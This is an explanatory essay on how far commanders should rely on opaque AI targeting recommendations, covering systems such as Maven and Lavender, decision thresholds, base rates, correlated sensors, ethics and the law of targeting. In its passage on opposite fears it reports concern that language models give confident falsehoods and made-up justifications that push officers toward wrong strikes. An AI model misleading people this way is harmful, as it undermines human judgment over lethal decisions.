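# How far a commander should rely on an opaque AI recommendation

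## What does it mean to rely on an AI recommendation in command?

A military decision-support system is software that gives an officer information, a ranking or a proposed action and leaves the decision to that officer. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones used decision trees that people wrote by hand. Many newer ones learn from data instead, and the officer often cannot follow how they reach their answers. The commander then has to decide how far to rely on a recommendation without being able to see the reasons for it.

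Suppose a drone passes over a road junction, and software draws a box round a vehicle on an officer's screen and labels it "hostile, 90 per cent". The officer can engage, hold fire or look again, perhaps by sending the drone round for a second pass or asking whether another sensor has picked up the same vehicle. Looking again takes time, and the vehicle may be gone by then. The decision seems to depend mostly on the 90 per cent figure, but the officer may not know what it measures. It could be a frequency that somebody checked against real vehicles, or just a number that looks like one. Nor does the officer know what in the image produced the label, because the box looks the same whether it was the vehicle's shape, its heat, or the fact that most vehicles on similar roads in the training images were hostile.

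In an ordinary headquarters, staff officers collect reports, work out what they mean and bring the commander something to decide on. The US Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) lists helping the commander make timely and accurate decisions among the staff's primary functions, and adds that staffs in recent exercises often failed to supply the information needed. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) similarly complains that staffs present raw data without analysis. It recommends that the staff's running estimates, which track whether an operation is still on course, include conclusions and recommendations with their risks. So software that produces a recommendation is doing a job that commanders already want their human staffs to do.

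The commander still makes the decision and is responsible for it. Under *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's manual on command, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they delegate based on their judgment of a subordinate's capabilities and experience. Software doesn't fit this arrangement well. A commander has watched the intelligence officer work for months, can ask her why she thinks a vehicle is a launcher, and can hold her to account if she was careless. The manual's passage on delegation is about people, but it's hard to see how a program could take on a responsibility that a deputy cannot.

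### Three kinds of output

When an AI system draws a box around a vehicle on a screen and labels it a launcher or a bus, it is classifying the vehicle. Maven, the targeting and battle-management software that Palantir develops for the US Department of Defense, produces large numbers of classifications. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow outlines mark potential targets, and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A classification is a claim about the present, so someone with a better view of the vehicle could determine whether it is a launcher.

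A ranking puts cases in order of priority, such as which target to strike first. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), the Israeli system Lavender gives each person in a database a risk score and ranks people by how likely they seem to pose a threat. Because a rank only compares a case with the others on the list, even a correct ranking can put someone who is probably harmless at the top. A ranking also depends on a judgment about what matters. "First" might mean most dangerous to one's own troops, most valuable to the enemy or easiest to hit. Somebody chose the measure, and the commander may disagree with that choice or not even know about it.

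AI can also recommend plans. A component of Maven suggests which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target, and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon official demonstrating how the software weighs the available assets and presents a commander with options. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024), by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, lists more ambitious uses that governments and vendors have proposed, including generating whole courses of action, planning resupply for a theatre of war and forecasting whether a chosen course will succeed.

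A plan can't be judged right against a single fact, because its success depends on what the enemy does next. Probasco and colleagues argue that more data cannot remove all of that uncertainty. They give the example of a fair coin, where enough tosses will establish the odds very precisely but won't help predict the next toss. They also cite research finding that few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated, except those based on physics. A "right" plan probably has to mean something weaker, such as one better than the staff would otherwise have come up with, and no one can check that by fighting the same battle again with the other plan.

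A good record at one kind of output is no evidence of a good record at another, yet a single line on a screen can contain every kind. A proposal to send a particular aircraft against the launcher at the top of the list assumes that the target is a launcher, that it is the most important target and that sending that aircraft is a sound way to hit it. If each assumption holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three hold about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Commercial products make the kinds of output even harder to separate. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in which one assistant identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands to a drone. They worry that operators will use such a tool for tasks on which nobody has tested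 it.

### What makes a model opaque

A model is opaque if its user cannot follow or check how it gets from input to output. The definition refers to the user because the engineer who trained a model may be able to follow or check more of this process than the officer who reads its output.

Neural networks are hard to explain partly because of their size. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, contrasts them with programs that apply explicit rules. A reader can trace a rule-based program step by step. A neural network learns from examples and can recognise patterns where no clear rule exists, which is why armed forces want it for messy imagery, but what it has learned is stored in a very large set of numerical weights. The weights contain no written reason such as "because it has a launch rail", so giving the officer all of them would not explain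 the recommendation.

Secrecy is a separate obstacle. Wood and colleagues note that states and firms keep much of the design of military systems classified or only partly public, and they had to extrapolate for some systems in their survey. One example is Titan, a truck that carries Palantir's targeting software and can run it without a cloud connection. The US Army recently received two, and outsiders know little about how they work except that they use AI for targeting. The unit that operates a Titan will know more, but may not know what data the contractor trained it on.

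When a system combines data from many sources, even a user with every clearance can be unable to see how it reached its recommendation. Judging by Palantir's public demonstrations, Maven draws on more than 150 sources. In MetaConstellation, another Palantir product, image-recognition models process pictures, language models process text, and other models process the remaining streams, while the user sees the final output. If a mistranslated phone call led the system to classify an ambiguous image as "hostile", that output might not show that the call had affected the result.

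Time also limits how well people can understand a recommendation. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has said Maven can produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. The article also says that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, has reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in Operation Iraqi Freedom. Combining these separate claims gives only a rough estimate, but 20 people handling 1,000 recommendations an hour could give each one 72 seconds of one person's attention. At that pace, even a simple rule-based program is opaque in practice, because people don't have time to examine how it reached each recommendation.

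These obstacles need different remedies. A clearance gets round secrecy, a log of sources helps with fused data, and a slower tempo gives time to check, but none of these makes a neural network readable. Experience with a system partly makes up for this, but the model behind a familiar screen can change. Newsmax reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon was considering Google, xAI and OpenAI to replace Claude, the Anthropic model through which users put questions to Maven in ordinary language. An officer's knowledge of when the old model goes wrong may not apply to the new one.

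### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Reliance is whether a person follows advice, while trust is an attitude. Balis and O'Neill take trust to mean positive expectations about how a system will behave, without assuming that the system has motives. They acknowledge that some writers reject the word for machines, arguing that trust involves a belief in the other party's goodwill and a machine has none.

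Officers do not always act on an AI recommendation according to how much they trust the system. An officer who distrusts it may fire anyway because a vehicle is closing on a checkpoint and there is no time for a second pass. Another may think the software excellent and still hold fire because standing orders require a second source. Whether people are killed or saved depends on what the officers do, which a questionnaire about trust would misdescribe in both cases.

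A recommendation can be right or wrong, and the officer can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a system issues 100 recommendations to engage, and 90 of them are right. One officer follows them all, while another rejects 20, of which 5 were wrong.

| Outcome | Officer who follows all 100 | Officer who rejects 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and followed | 90 | 75 |
| Right and rejected | 0 | 15 |
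| Wrong and followed | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong and rejected | 0 | 5 |

The second officer's doubts did help to find errors. Rejecting twenty recommendations at random would have caught two of the errors on average. This officer caught five, but also rejected fifteen sound recommendations. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm comes from following a wrong recommendation and how much from rejecting a sound one, which the table does not show.

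Appropriate reliance means following advice when, and only when, doing so gives the better expected result. A commander who acts on well-founded advice that turns out wrong has still relied on it appropriately. Ignoring good advice is inappropriate even if no harm follows. Automation bias is following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is following it less than its accuracy warrants. Both terms describe a pattern measured against the machine's accuracy, so a single strike on a machine's recommendation, however bad, does not establish automation bias.

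Real decisions also don't always fit the table neatly. An officer who takes another look has neither followed nor rejected the recommendation, though the delay becomes a rejection if the vehicle drives off in the meantime. A command will also find some cells much easier to fill in than others. A strike leaves wreckage that somebody can inspect, but if the officer holds fire and the vehicle disappears, perhaps nobody will ever learn what it was.

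### Systems in use in 2026

Maven is the largest system with much public information available. According to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States went to war with Iran. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. Much of the use is probably routine. The Marines now file their situation reports through a Maven application, and officials say the software processes some 6 million pages of text a day.

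Maven is also a targeting tool. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran campaign, about 340 a day. That figure doesn't show what share of Maven's recommendations were right, and the Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Newsmax on how the system had performed in the war.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the alliance's strategic command. According to DefenseScoop, NATO said the system was for fusing intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions. It reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for the alliance's classified network. Member states do not have to adopt Maven. Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reports in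 *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, and in April the head of Germany's cyber command ruled out buying it, saying it was unthinkable that a private firm's staff should have access to a national military database. Palantir says the customer decides whether company staff take part at all.

Israel has used Lavender for people and a companion system, Gospel, for buildings, tunnels and other infrastructure. Israel says a human operator must always approve a strike. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Clearview AI has offered Ukraine its facial-recognition software. The exact uses are not public, but Wood and colleagues suppose that the likely ones include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints.

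### Two opposite fears

One fear is that commanders will approve whatever the machine recommends. Wood and colleagues argue that software that nominates targets is more troubling in this respect than software that only processes intelligence, even when both make the same mistakes. An officer who receives a nomination can leave the decision about who might live or die to the software, and the way the screen frames a recommendation may make the officer more likely to accept it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published a version of Probasco and colleagues' study, adds that language models can produce confident-sounding falsehoods and made-up justifications, and can make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. It expects stress to make matters worse.

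The opposite worry is that armed forces will waste good advice. Balis and O'Neill think too many people still do military work that technology does better and faster, and that the usual insistence on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate response. They argue that the use of AI in command will fall well short of its potential unless headquarters, training and careers change. They criticize the institution more than the individual officer who overrules a correct classification, but in both cases a sound recommendation goes unused.

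The remedies conflict. A headquarters worried about rubber-stamping will add second readers and delays, and one worried about waste will want to remove them. A command can have both problems at once. The second officer in the table rejected fifteen good recommendations and still acted on five bad ones.

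## How likely must a recommendation be right before acting is the better choice?

The officer who rejected 20 of 100 recommendations avoided five wrong strikes and passed up fifteen sound ones. Rejecting them was the better choice only if a wrong strike does more than three times as much harm as passing up a sound one. A commander can compare the same harms when deciding whether to act on a single recommendation.

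### The action threshold

In the road junction example, let p be the probability that the vehicle is hostile, given everything the officer knows and not just the figure on the screen. Let W be how much worse it is to fire than to hold fire if the vehicle is harmless. Let M be how much worse it is to hold fire than to fire if the vehicle is hostile.

Firing is a mistake only if the vehicle is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is a mistake only if the vehicle is hostile, so its expected cost is p × M. Firing has the lower expected cost when

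(1 − p) × W < p × M

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > W / (W + M).

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. Suppose the vehicle stands among houses and would do little damage if it drove away. An officer might put W at 19 and M at 1, which gives a threshold of 19/20, or 95 per cent. A recommendation that is 90 per cent likely to be right isn't good enough. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50 per cent. For an incoming missile, a wasted interceptor might cost 1 and a missile that gets through might cost 9, so the threshold is 10 per cent, and a ship should fire at a radar track that is probably a false alarm. (This assumes that the track can't be an airliner. If it can, W is enormous.)

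The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so values of 1,900 and 100 give the same threshold as 19 and 1. The officer therefore has to say how many missed launchers would be as bad as one wrong strike, but doesn't have to put a price on a life.

No one can tell what to do from a probability without a threshold. In War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, Eichler and Thompson imagine a soldier whose tablet reports that three men approaching his platoon have a 59 per cent chance of being hostile. They think some soldiers would read this as a coin toss and others as a near certainty, depending on temperament and experience. On the threshold view, 59 per cent is far too low to act on for the vehicle among the houses but far more than enough for the missile.

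The approach is best known from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer set it out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who isn't sure that a patient has a disease must weigh the harm of treating a healthy person against the benefit of treating a sick one. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. This is the formula above, with B in place of M and H in place of W.

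Doctors have not widely adopted the formula. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, the thresholds it produces have looked implausibly different from the ones doctors apply in practice. That could be because people don't minimise expected loss, or because analysts put the wrong inputs into the formula. For example, they double count an outcome when the definition of the disease already includes the outcome treatment is meant to prevent.

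The word "hostile" can lead to the same mistake. Suppose a vehicle has a 60 per cent chance of belonging to the enemy, half of the enemy's vehicles go on to attack, and an attack causes a loss of 10. The expected loss from holding fire is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. An analyst can include the chance of an attack in p, which becomes 30 per cent, or in M, which becomes 5. Including it in both gives an expected loss of 1.5, which understates the case for firing by half. The officer therefore needs to know whether "hostile" on the screen means "belongs to the enemy" or "is about to attack".

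### Checking first

Often the officer can also take another look. Suppose that in the first case, with W at 19 and M at 1, a second pass by the drone would show for certain whether the vehicle is hostile, but would add a loss of 0.2. The officer would then fire only at a hostile vehicle, so the total loss would be 0.2. Firing at once is better than checking only if 19 × (1 − p) is below 0.2, which requires p to be above about 98.9 per cent. Holding fire without a check is better than checking only if p is below 20 per cent.

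Between those values the officer should check. At 90 per cent, the expected loss is 1.9 from firing, 0.9 from holding fire and 0.2 from checking. Being able to check at so small a loss also makes firing at once harder to justify. An officer who is 96 per cent sure should fire if the only alternative is to let the vehicle go, but if a drone is overhead, the officer should send it round for another look.

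In general, if a conclusive check entails a loss of c, it is worth making when p lies between c/M and 1 − c/W. Pauker and Kassirer call the lower limit the "testing" threshold and the upper one the "test-treatment" threshold. The loss c has to include everything that may go wrong during the delay, such as the vehicle driving off. If checking would take longer than the missile's flight, it amounts to holding fire, so the 10 per cent threshold still applies.

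Few real checks settle the matter, though. According to a National Academies text, a test is useful only if its result can move the probability from one side of the threshold to the other. In its example, the probability of disease is 98 per cent after an abnormal exercise test and 76 per cent after a normal one. A doctor whose threshold for treatment is 50 per cent would treat the patient either way, so the test is pointless. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the doctor would treat only after an abnormal result.

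Suppose the second pass gives the right answer nine times in ten, whether the vehicle is hostile or harmless, and still carries a loss of 0.2. It is then worth making only when p is between 75 and about 98.3 per cent. Below about 68 per cent it would be useless even if it carried no loss, because a second "hostile" would still leave p under 95 per cent. An officer with a weak first indication may therefore need a better sensor or several checks, rather than one more look of the same quality.

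A check may also endanger soldiers who have to move closer. The formula treats this risk like any other downside of checking, so if it is high enough, the officer decides without the check. Haque (2012) rejects this in *Killing in the Fog of War*. He argues that soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required level of certainty, or hold their fire. He also argues that they must then take further precautions, unless these would increase the risk to soldiers substantially more than they would reduce the risk to civilians.

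### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

The officer still needs a value for p, which a detector's test results alone can't provide. If a detector flags 90 per cent of hostile vehicles and 5 per cent of civilian ones, the probability that a flagged vehicle is hostile also depends on the base rate, which is the share of hostile vehicles among all those the detector examines.

| | 20 hostile in 1,000 vehicles | 500 hostile in 1,000 vehicles |
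|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged | 18 | 450 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 49 | 25 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 27% | 95% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. On the first road it has 980 civilian vehicles to make mistakes about, and 5 per cent of 980 is more than twice the number of hostile vehicles it finds. A supplier could truthfully say that the product detects 90 per cent of hostile vehicles, and an officer could easily hear that 90 per cent of flagged vehicles are hostile. (Whether the confidence figure on a screen already allows for the base rate is a matter of calibration, and the officer can't tell by looking at it.)

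The calculation is easier in odds. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a hostile vehicle as a civilian one (0.90/0.05), so a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is hostile by 18. On the first road, the odds go from 20:980 to 18:49, or about 27 per cent. The officer there should check, since 27 per cent lies between 20 and 98.9. With the stakes of the missile example, 27 per cent would be more than enough to justify acting. A threshold of 95 per cent means odds of 19:1, which a single flag can reach only if slightly more than half of the vehicles on the road are hostile.

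Base rates also change during a campaign. If a force destroys fifteen of the twenty hostile vehicles on the first road, five are left among 985. The detector will flag four or five of them and the same 49 civilian ones, so its precision falls to about 8 per cent without any change in the software. The base rate will usually be an estimate, because nobody counts the hostile vehicles on a road in wartime. Here a local officer may know something the model doesn't account for, for example that the enemy uses the road only at night.

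### When a second source helps

Suppose a second detector of the same quality checks the vehicles flagged on the first road. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it will confirm about 16 of the 18 hostile vehicles and two or three of the 49 civilian ones, raising precision from 27 to 87 per cent. But if it only repeats the first detector's feed, it will confirm all 67 flags and precision will stay at 27 per cent, although the officer now sees two systems in agreement.

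Most pairs of sources probably fall somewhere in between. If the second detector also misidentifies half of the vehicles that the first got wrong, perhaps because both mistake a drilling rig for a launcher, about 24 false calls remain and precision reaches only 40 per cent. So a command needs to know how often the second source confirms the first one's mistakes, which can't be worked out from the second source's overall accuracy. Two programs trained on the same images could share many errors, and a person looking at the same blurred picture may share some of them too.

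If both detectors must agree, the commander will miss more hostile vehicles, even when the detectors are independent. The first detector alone finds 18 of the 20 hostile vehicles, while both detectors identify only about 16.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a more general result for a person who makes a numerical forecast and can adjust it using an AI signal. If the signal tracks the truth and its errors run opposite to the person's, some use of it is sure to improve the forecast. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less reliable, for the same to hold. The result concerns squared errors in forecasts, not strikes, but the same trade-off applies to a commander choosing a second source. A mediocre sensor can be more useful than an excellent one if it fails for different reasons from the first source and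 the excellent one does not.

### Who sets the costs

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) separates prediction from judgment. Prediction is filling in missing information from the data available, while judgment is "the specification of payoffs", or deciding what each outcome is worth. In the threshold formula, p is a prediction and W and M are judgments. A better detector will move p closer to 0 or 100 per cent, but it will not change the 95 per cent threshold.

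They argue that easier prediction makes judgment more valuable, because somebody must decide what to do about each new prediction. If a commander can specify the payoffs in advance, a single judgment can cover thousands of cases and the decision moves up to headquarters. If the payoffs depend on local detail, people further down have to judge each case. The vehicle is an example of the second kind, because W is high when it stands among houses and much lower when it is alone in open desert. A single threshold for a whole theatre would be too low among the houses and too high in the desert.

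Deciding how good or bad each outcome would be doesn't correct a bad prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. They consider it dangerous where goals are clear but data are sparse, and give targeting error as an example.

Whoever configures the software can also set this threshold without the commander noticing. For example, a program might outline every vehicle that scores above 50 per cent. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what an officer should look at, because a false outline wastes only a few seconds of attention. As a rule for firing, it would treat firing wrongly and holding fire wrongly as equally bad. An officer who takes the outline as advice to fire is using a threshold that nobody meant for that purpose.

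The idea of leaving values to people and arithmetic to a machine is decades older than current AI. In *JUDGE*, a computer-assisted technique for deciding which requests for air strikes to meet, people rated the value of each target and the program used the ratings to allocate aircraft. In a laboratory evaluation, fourteen officer cadets at the University of California at Los Angeles worked with it for two hours a day over eight weeks, alongside a version of the method then in use. An experiment like this can show whether people can supply such ratings, but not whether the ratings are correct, because there is nothing to check them against.

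A commander who will have to answer for a lost platoon, but probably not for killing the driver of a misidentified vehicle, also has an incentive to set W too low. In medicine, the patient who bears the harm can have a say in how much it counts, and Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the formula for that purpose, but the driver has no say. The law limits how low a commander can set W, but it doesn't specify its value.

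### Can civilian deaths and mission failure share a scale?

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose much the same comparison for military targets. They consider an attack warranted when the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by the chance of causing it. If the strike is equally likely to kill the target whether the target is a civilian or a fighter, that likelihood cancels out, leaving the threshold formula plus a factor for how far the target's death would produce the effect the attacker wants.

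Suppose an attacker thinks the benefit of crippling an insurgent group's command equals the harm of killing the wrong man. If killing the leader would achieve the full benefit, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a deputy would soon take over and the attack would achieve only a quarter of the benefit, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80 per cent. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, because nobody can express the value of an attack's effect in numbers. They intend the formulas to show which considerations should raise or lower the certainty a commander demands.

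Some people doubt that such values can be compared. Delegates at the conference that drafted the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions objected that civilian losses and military advantage have no common measure by which to weigh them. They feared that attackers would override any protection by claiming a large enough advantage. Schmitt and Schauss call these fair concerns.

One reply is that the officer has to fire or hold fire anyway, and either choice implies a comparison between the two possible harms. An officer trying to minimise harm who calls in a strike when three men are 59 per cent likely to be hostile must think that killing three harmless men is less than 1.44 times (59/41) as bad as letting three hostile ones come closer. Writing the ratio down lets others object to it. I don't think this reply fully answers the delegates, though.

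Firing commits the soldier to some ratio, but that doesn't show the ratio is defensible. A soldier can also follow a rule that involves no ratio, such as never firing without a second source.

Even a rough comparison is useful. If a staff can agree only that a wrong strike is between 9 and 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold lies between 90 and 95 per cent. A recommendation that is 70 per cent likely to be right falls below the threshold whichever ratio is correct, so the staff needs to argue only about the few recommendations whose likelihood of being right is between 90 and 95 per cent.

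Taken literally, the view that no military gain can outweigh a civilian death makes W infinite and the threshold 100 per cent, so nobody could ever fire. *Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends a more careful version, in which some moral considerations outweigh any number of lesser ones. It uses orthodox expected utility theory, which also underlies the threshold, to answer the objection that this position can't cope with risk. Someone who holds that no number of small conveniences can justify a death can therefore still reason about probabilities.

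Haque has a different objection, which seems to me the most serious one.

Weighing harms against each other ignores the moral difference between killing people and letting them die, and in many situations it would permit soldiers to kill someone who is probably a civilian. Suppose a man may be a bomber who would kill nine people. If we count only lives, W is 1 and M is 9, so the threshold is 10 per cent, as it was for the missile. But an interceptor fired at a false track kills nobody, whereas a soldier who shoots at 10 per cent will deliberately kill a civilian nine times in ten.

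Under Haque's alternative, a soldier may not attack without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however much is at stake. Beyond that minimum, the certainty required also depends on the consequences of error, with extra weight against killing. Schmitt and Schauss summarise his example of three armed men. The soldier needs the highest of Haque's levels of certainty if the men pose no immediate threat, the second-highest if they are about to attack a similar number of people, and only the minimum if they are about to attack substantially more.

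In the formula, the extra weight multiplies W, and the floor is a separate minimum that p must also meet. A weight of 4 raises the threshold for the bomber from 10 to only 31 per cent (4/13), so the floor is the main protection for a man who is probably harmless. Anyone who accepts the floor must also accept holding fire in some cases where shooting would lead to fewer expected deaths. At 40 per cent, for example, holding fire leads to 3.6 expected deaths among the possible victims, while shooting leads to 0.6 expected deaths of an innocent man.

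Philosophers who agree that the decision depends on more than numbers still disagree about what minimum probability to require. Ferzan, in *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), sets it at the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. She argues that raising the standard further to reflect the difference between killing and letting die counts that difference twice. Lazar, in *In dubious battle* (2018), thinks that a fixed standard like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles as a rule for killing, and finds it more promising to build moral constraints into decision theory. A minimum probability seems justified where acting means deliberately killing a person, but the case for one is much weaker where a false alarm wastes an interceptor.

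### When the probability is itself uncertain

An officer may be no surer of p than of W and M. Suppose a model is right 99 per cent of the time in terrain like its training data and 80 per cent of the time elsewhere, and the officer thinks this valley is equally likely to be either kind of terrain. For a single choice between firing and holding fire, only the average of p matters, because expected cost is linear in p. The average here is 89.5 per cent, below the 95 per cent needed to justify firing, so the officer should hold fire.

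The uncertainty makes it worth finding out whether the model works in this valley. Holding fire when the recommendation is 89.5 per cent likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.895. If the officer knew which kind of valley this was, they could fire in the first kind, with an expected loss of 0.19, and hold fire in the second, with an expected loss of 0.8. The average would be 0.495. Knowing would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.4 on a single recommendation, which is twice the loss from the drone's second pass, and the answer would apply to every later recommendation in the same valley.

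An average also describes a whole campaign poorly. At 340 strikes a day, the rate in the Iran campaign, a model that is right 99 per cent of the time would produce three or four wrong strikes daily, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time would produce 68. The average of the two is about 36 a day, which is far from what either model would produce.

When the officer can estimate p only as a range, one cautious rule is to choose the action with the lower worst-case expected loss. If p for the vehicle is between 85 and 97 per cent, the expected loss could be as high as 2.85 (0.15 × 19) from firing but at most 0.97 from holding fire, so the officer should hold fire or check. If p for a missile track is between 5 and 40 per cent, the expected loss is at most 0.95 from firing but could be as high as 3.6 from holding fire, so under the same rule the ship should fire.

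Better estimates of the costs may be needed more urgently than better estimates of p. *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* (2023) calculates how much worse decisions become when the inputs contain errors. Errors in the costs could do more damage than errors in the probability. In some cases, typically when one outcome was much more likely than the other, errors in the costs made the expected loss three times higher than the best achievable. The study used abstract numbers for the costs, but a command that buys a better detector while guessing at W could have the same problem.

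A commander who estimates p from the command's own record can also get it wrong. Just Security recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal of more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the dead were near a legitimate target, so one in five isn't the rate of misidentification, but many of the deaths appeared to result from flawed or outdated intelligence that confused civilians with combatants. The acknowledged rate was under 0.7 per cent of strikes, and a commander who took that as the chance of error would have put p above 99 per cent, high enough in the first case to fire without a second look.

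## How certain do the law and military rules require a commander to be?

A commander who trusted the coalition's acknowledged error rate would have been far too confident, but that mistake alone wouldn't have made the next strike unlawful. The law of war requires a reasonable belief, based on the information available, that the target is a military one. No treaty gives the required certainty as a percentage. Armed forces add their own rules, which sometimes require more certainty than the law does but also express it in words rather than numbers.

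### What the treaty requires in case of doubt

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the main treaty on how states may conduct attacks. Under article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. Attackers in doubt must presume that these are not contributing to military action. A lorry may or may not count as such an object, so article 52 may not cover the vehicle at the road junction, though article 50 still protects the driver.

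States have not read the word "doubt" literally. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that article 50 applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. A literal reading would rule out almost every attack, because a drone's picture rarely excludes every innocent explanation.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it isn't. Britain takes "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. On that reading, the officer can skip the drone's second pass if the vehicle is about to open fire, but would struggle to justify skipping it if waiting had no disadvantage.

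Even if a commander is certain of the target, the attack may still be unlawful, because the Protocol also forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. A commander can't judge that harm from a label of "hostile, 99 per cent" on a vehicle, because the label contains no information about who is in the house next to it.

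Several of the states that use AI most heavily in targeting, including the main users of Maven and Lavender, have not joined Protocol I, so it doesn't bind them as a treaty. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 ratifications by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel, India and Turkey have not joined either. Customary law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation, still binds these states, and it includes the ban on attacking civilians. It less clearly includes the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, and the United States denied for years that it did.

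### The reasonable commander

The best-known judicial reading of these articles is *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), decided by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Galic was a general whose Bosnian Serb troops had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo during the siege. The judges accepted that it can be difficult to tell who is a civilian, and said an attacker may consider clothing, activity, age and sex, among other things. They held that nobody may attack a person when "it is not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant, given the attacker's circumstances and information.

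An attacker can therefore have some doubt and still act lawfully, but a sincere belief isn't enough if it is unreasonable. In discussing proportionality, the judges described a "reasonably well-informed" person who makes reasonable use of the available information. An officer would probably not meet that description if his unit had a report showing that the software fails in this kind of terrain and he never opened it.

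Convicting a commander requires more than showing that he should have held fire. The ICTY judges said the prosecution must prove that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. They also held that the crime covers recklessness but not negligence. A commander who carelessly breaks the rules on doubt and verification can therefore still be innocent of this crime, and an acquittal wouldn't show that he had been certain enough.

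Courts also have to judge the decision without hindsight. The tribunal's summary of the case, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), quotes Germany's declaration that decisions must be assessed on the information available at the time. The principle is older than the Protocol. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted General Lothar Rendulic over the devastation of northern Norway, which he had ordered because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges thought his decision was mistaken but defensible on the facts as they appeared to him.

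The same principle can count against an attacker whose attack turns out better than expected. In one of the Sarajevo shelling incidents, half the victims were soldiers, but the judges still found that the attack, when planned, was clearly expected to cause excessive civilian harm. If an officer fires at a vehicle with no good reason to think it hostile, finding a launcher in the wreckage doesn't make the decision reasonable.

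### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Soldiers mostly encounter the law through rules of engagement, the orders that tell them when they may use force. The card that US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 required "positive identification" before firing, which it defined as a reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military target. A soldier without positive identification had to ask the next higher commander. Reasonable certainty remains the usual American standard, but armed forces keep most current rules of engagement secret, and outsiders can't tell how strictly a particular headquarters applies it. It sounds more demanding than the tribunal's standard of reasonable belief, but nobody has defined how far the two standards differ.

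In May 2013 the Obama administration set a stricter standard for strikes on terrorist suspects outside areas of active hostilities. Commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure any non-combatants. The second requirement goes well beyond the Protocol, which allows civilian harm that isn't excessive. The administration adopted the standard as policy and didn't claim that the law required it, so later presidents could change it. The first Trump administration replaced it with looser rules in 2017, and the Biden administration restored near certainty in 2022. In early 2025 news organisations reported that President Trump had relaxed the limits again, so a commander can't assume that near certainty still applies.

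The Department of Defense Law of War Manual sets out the Pentagon's view of the law for all the services. Earlier editions denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Under the July 2023 edition, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

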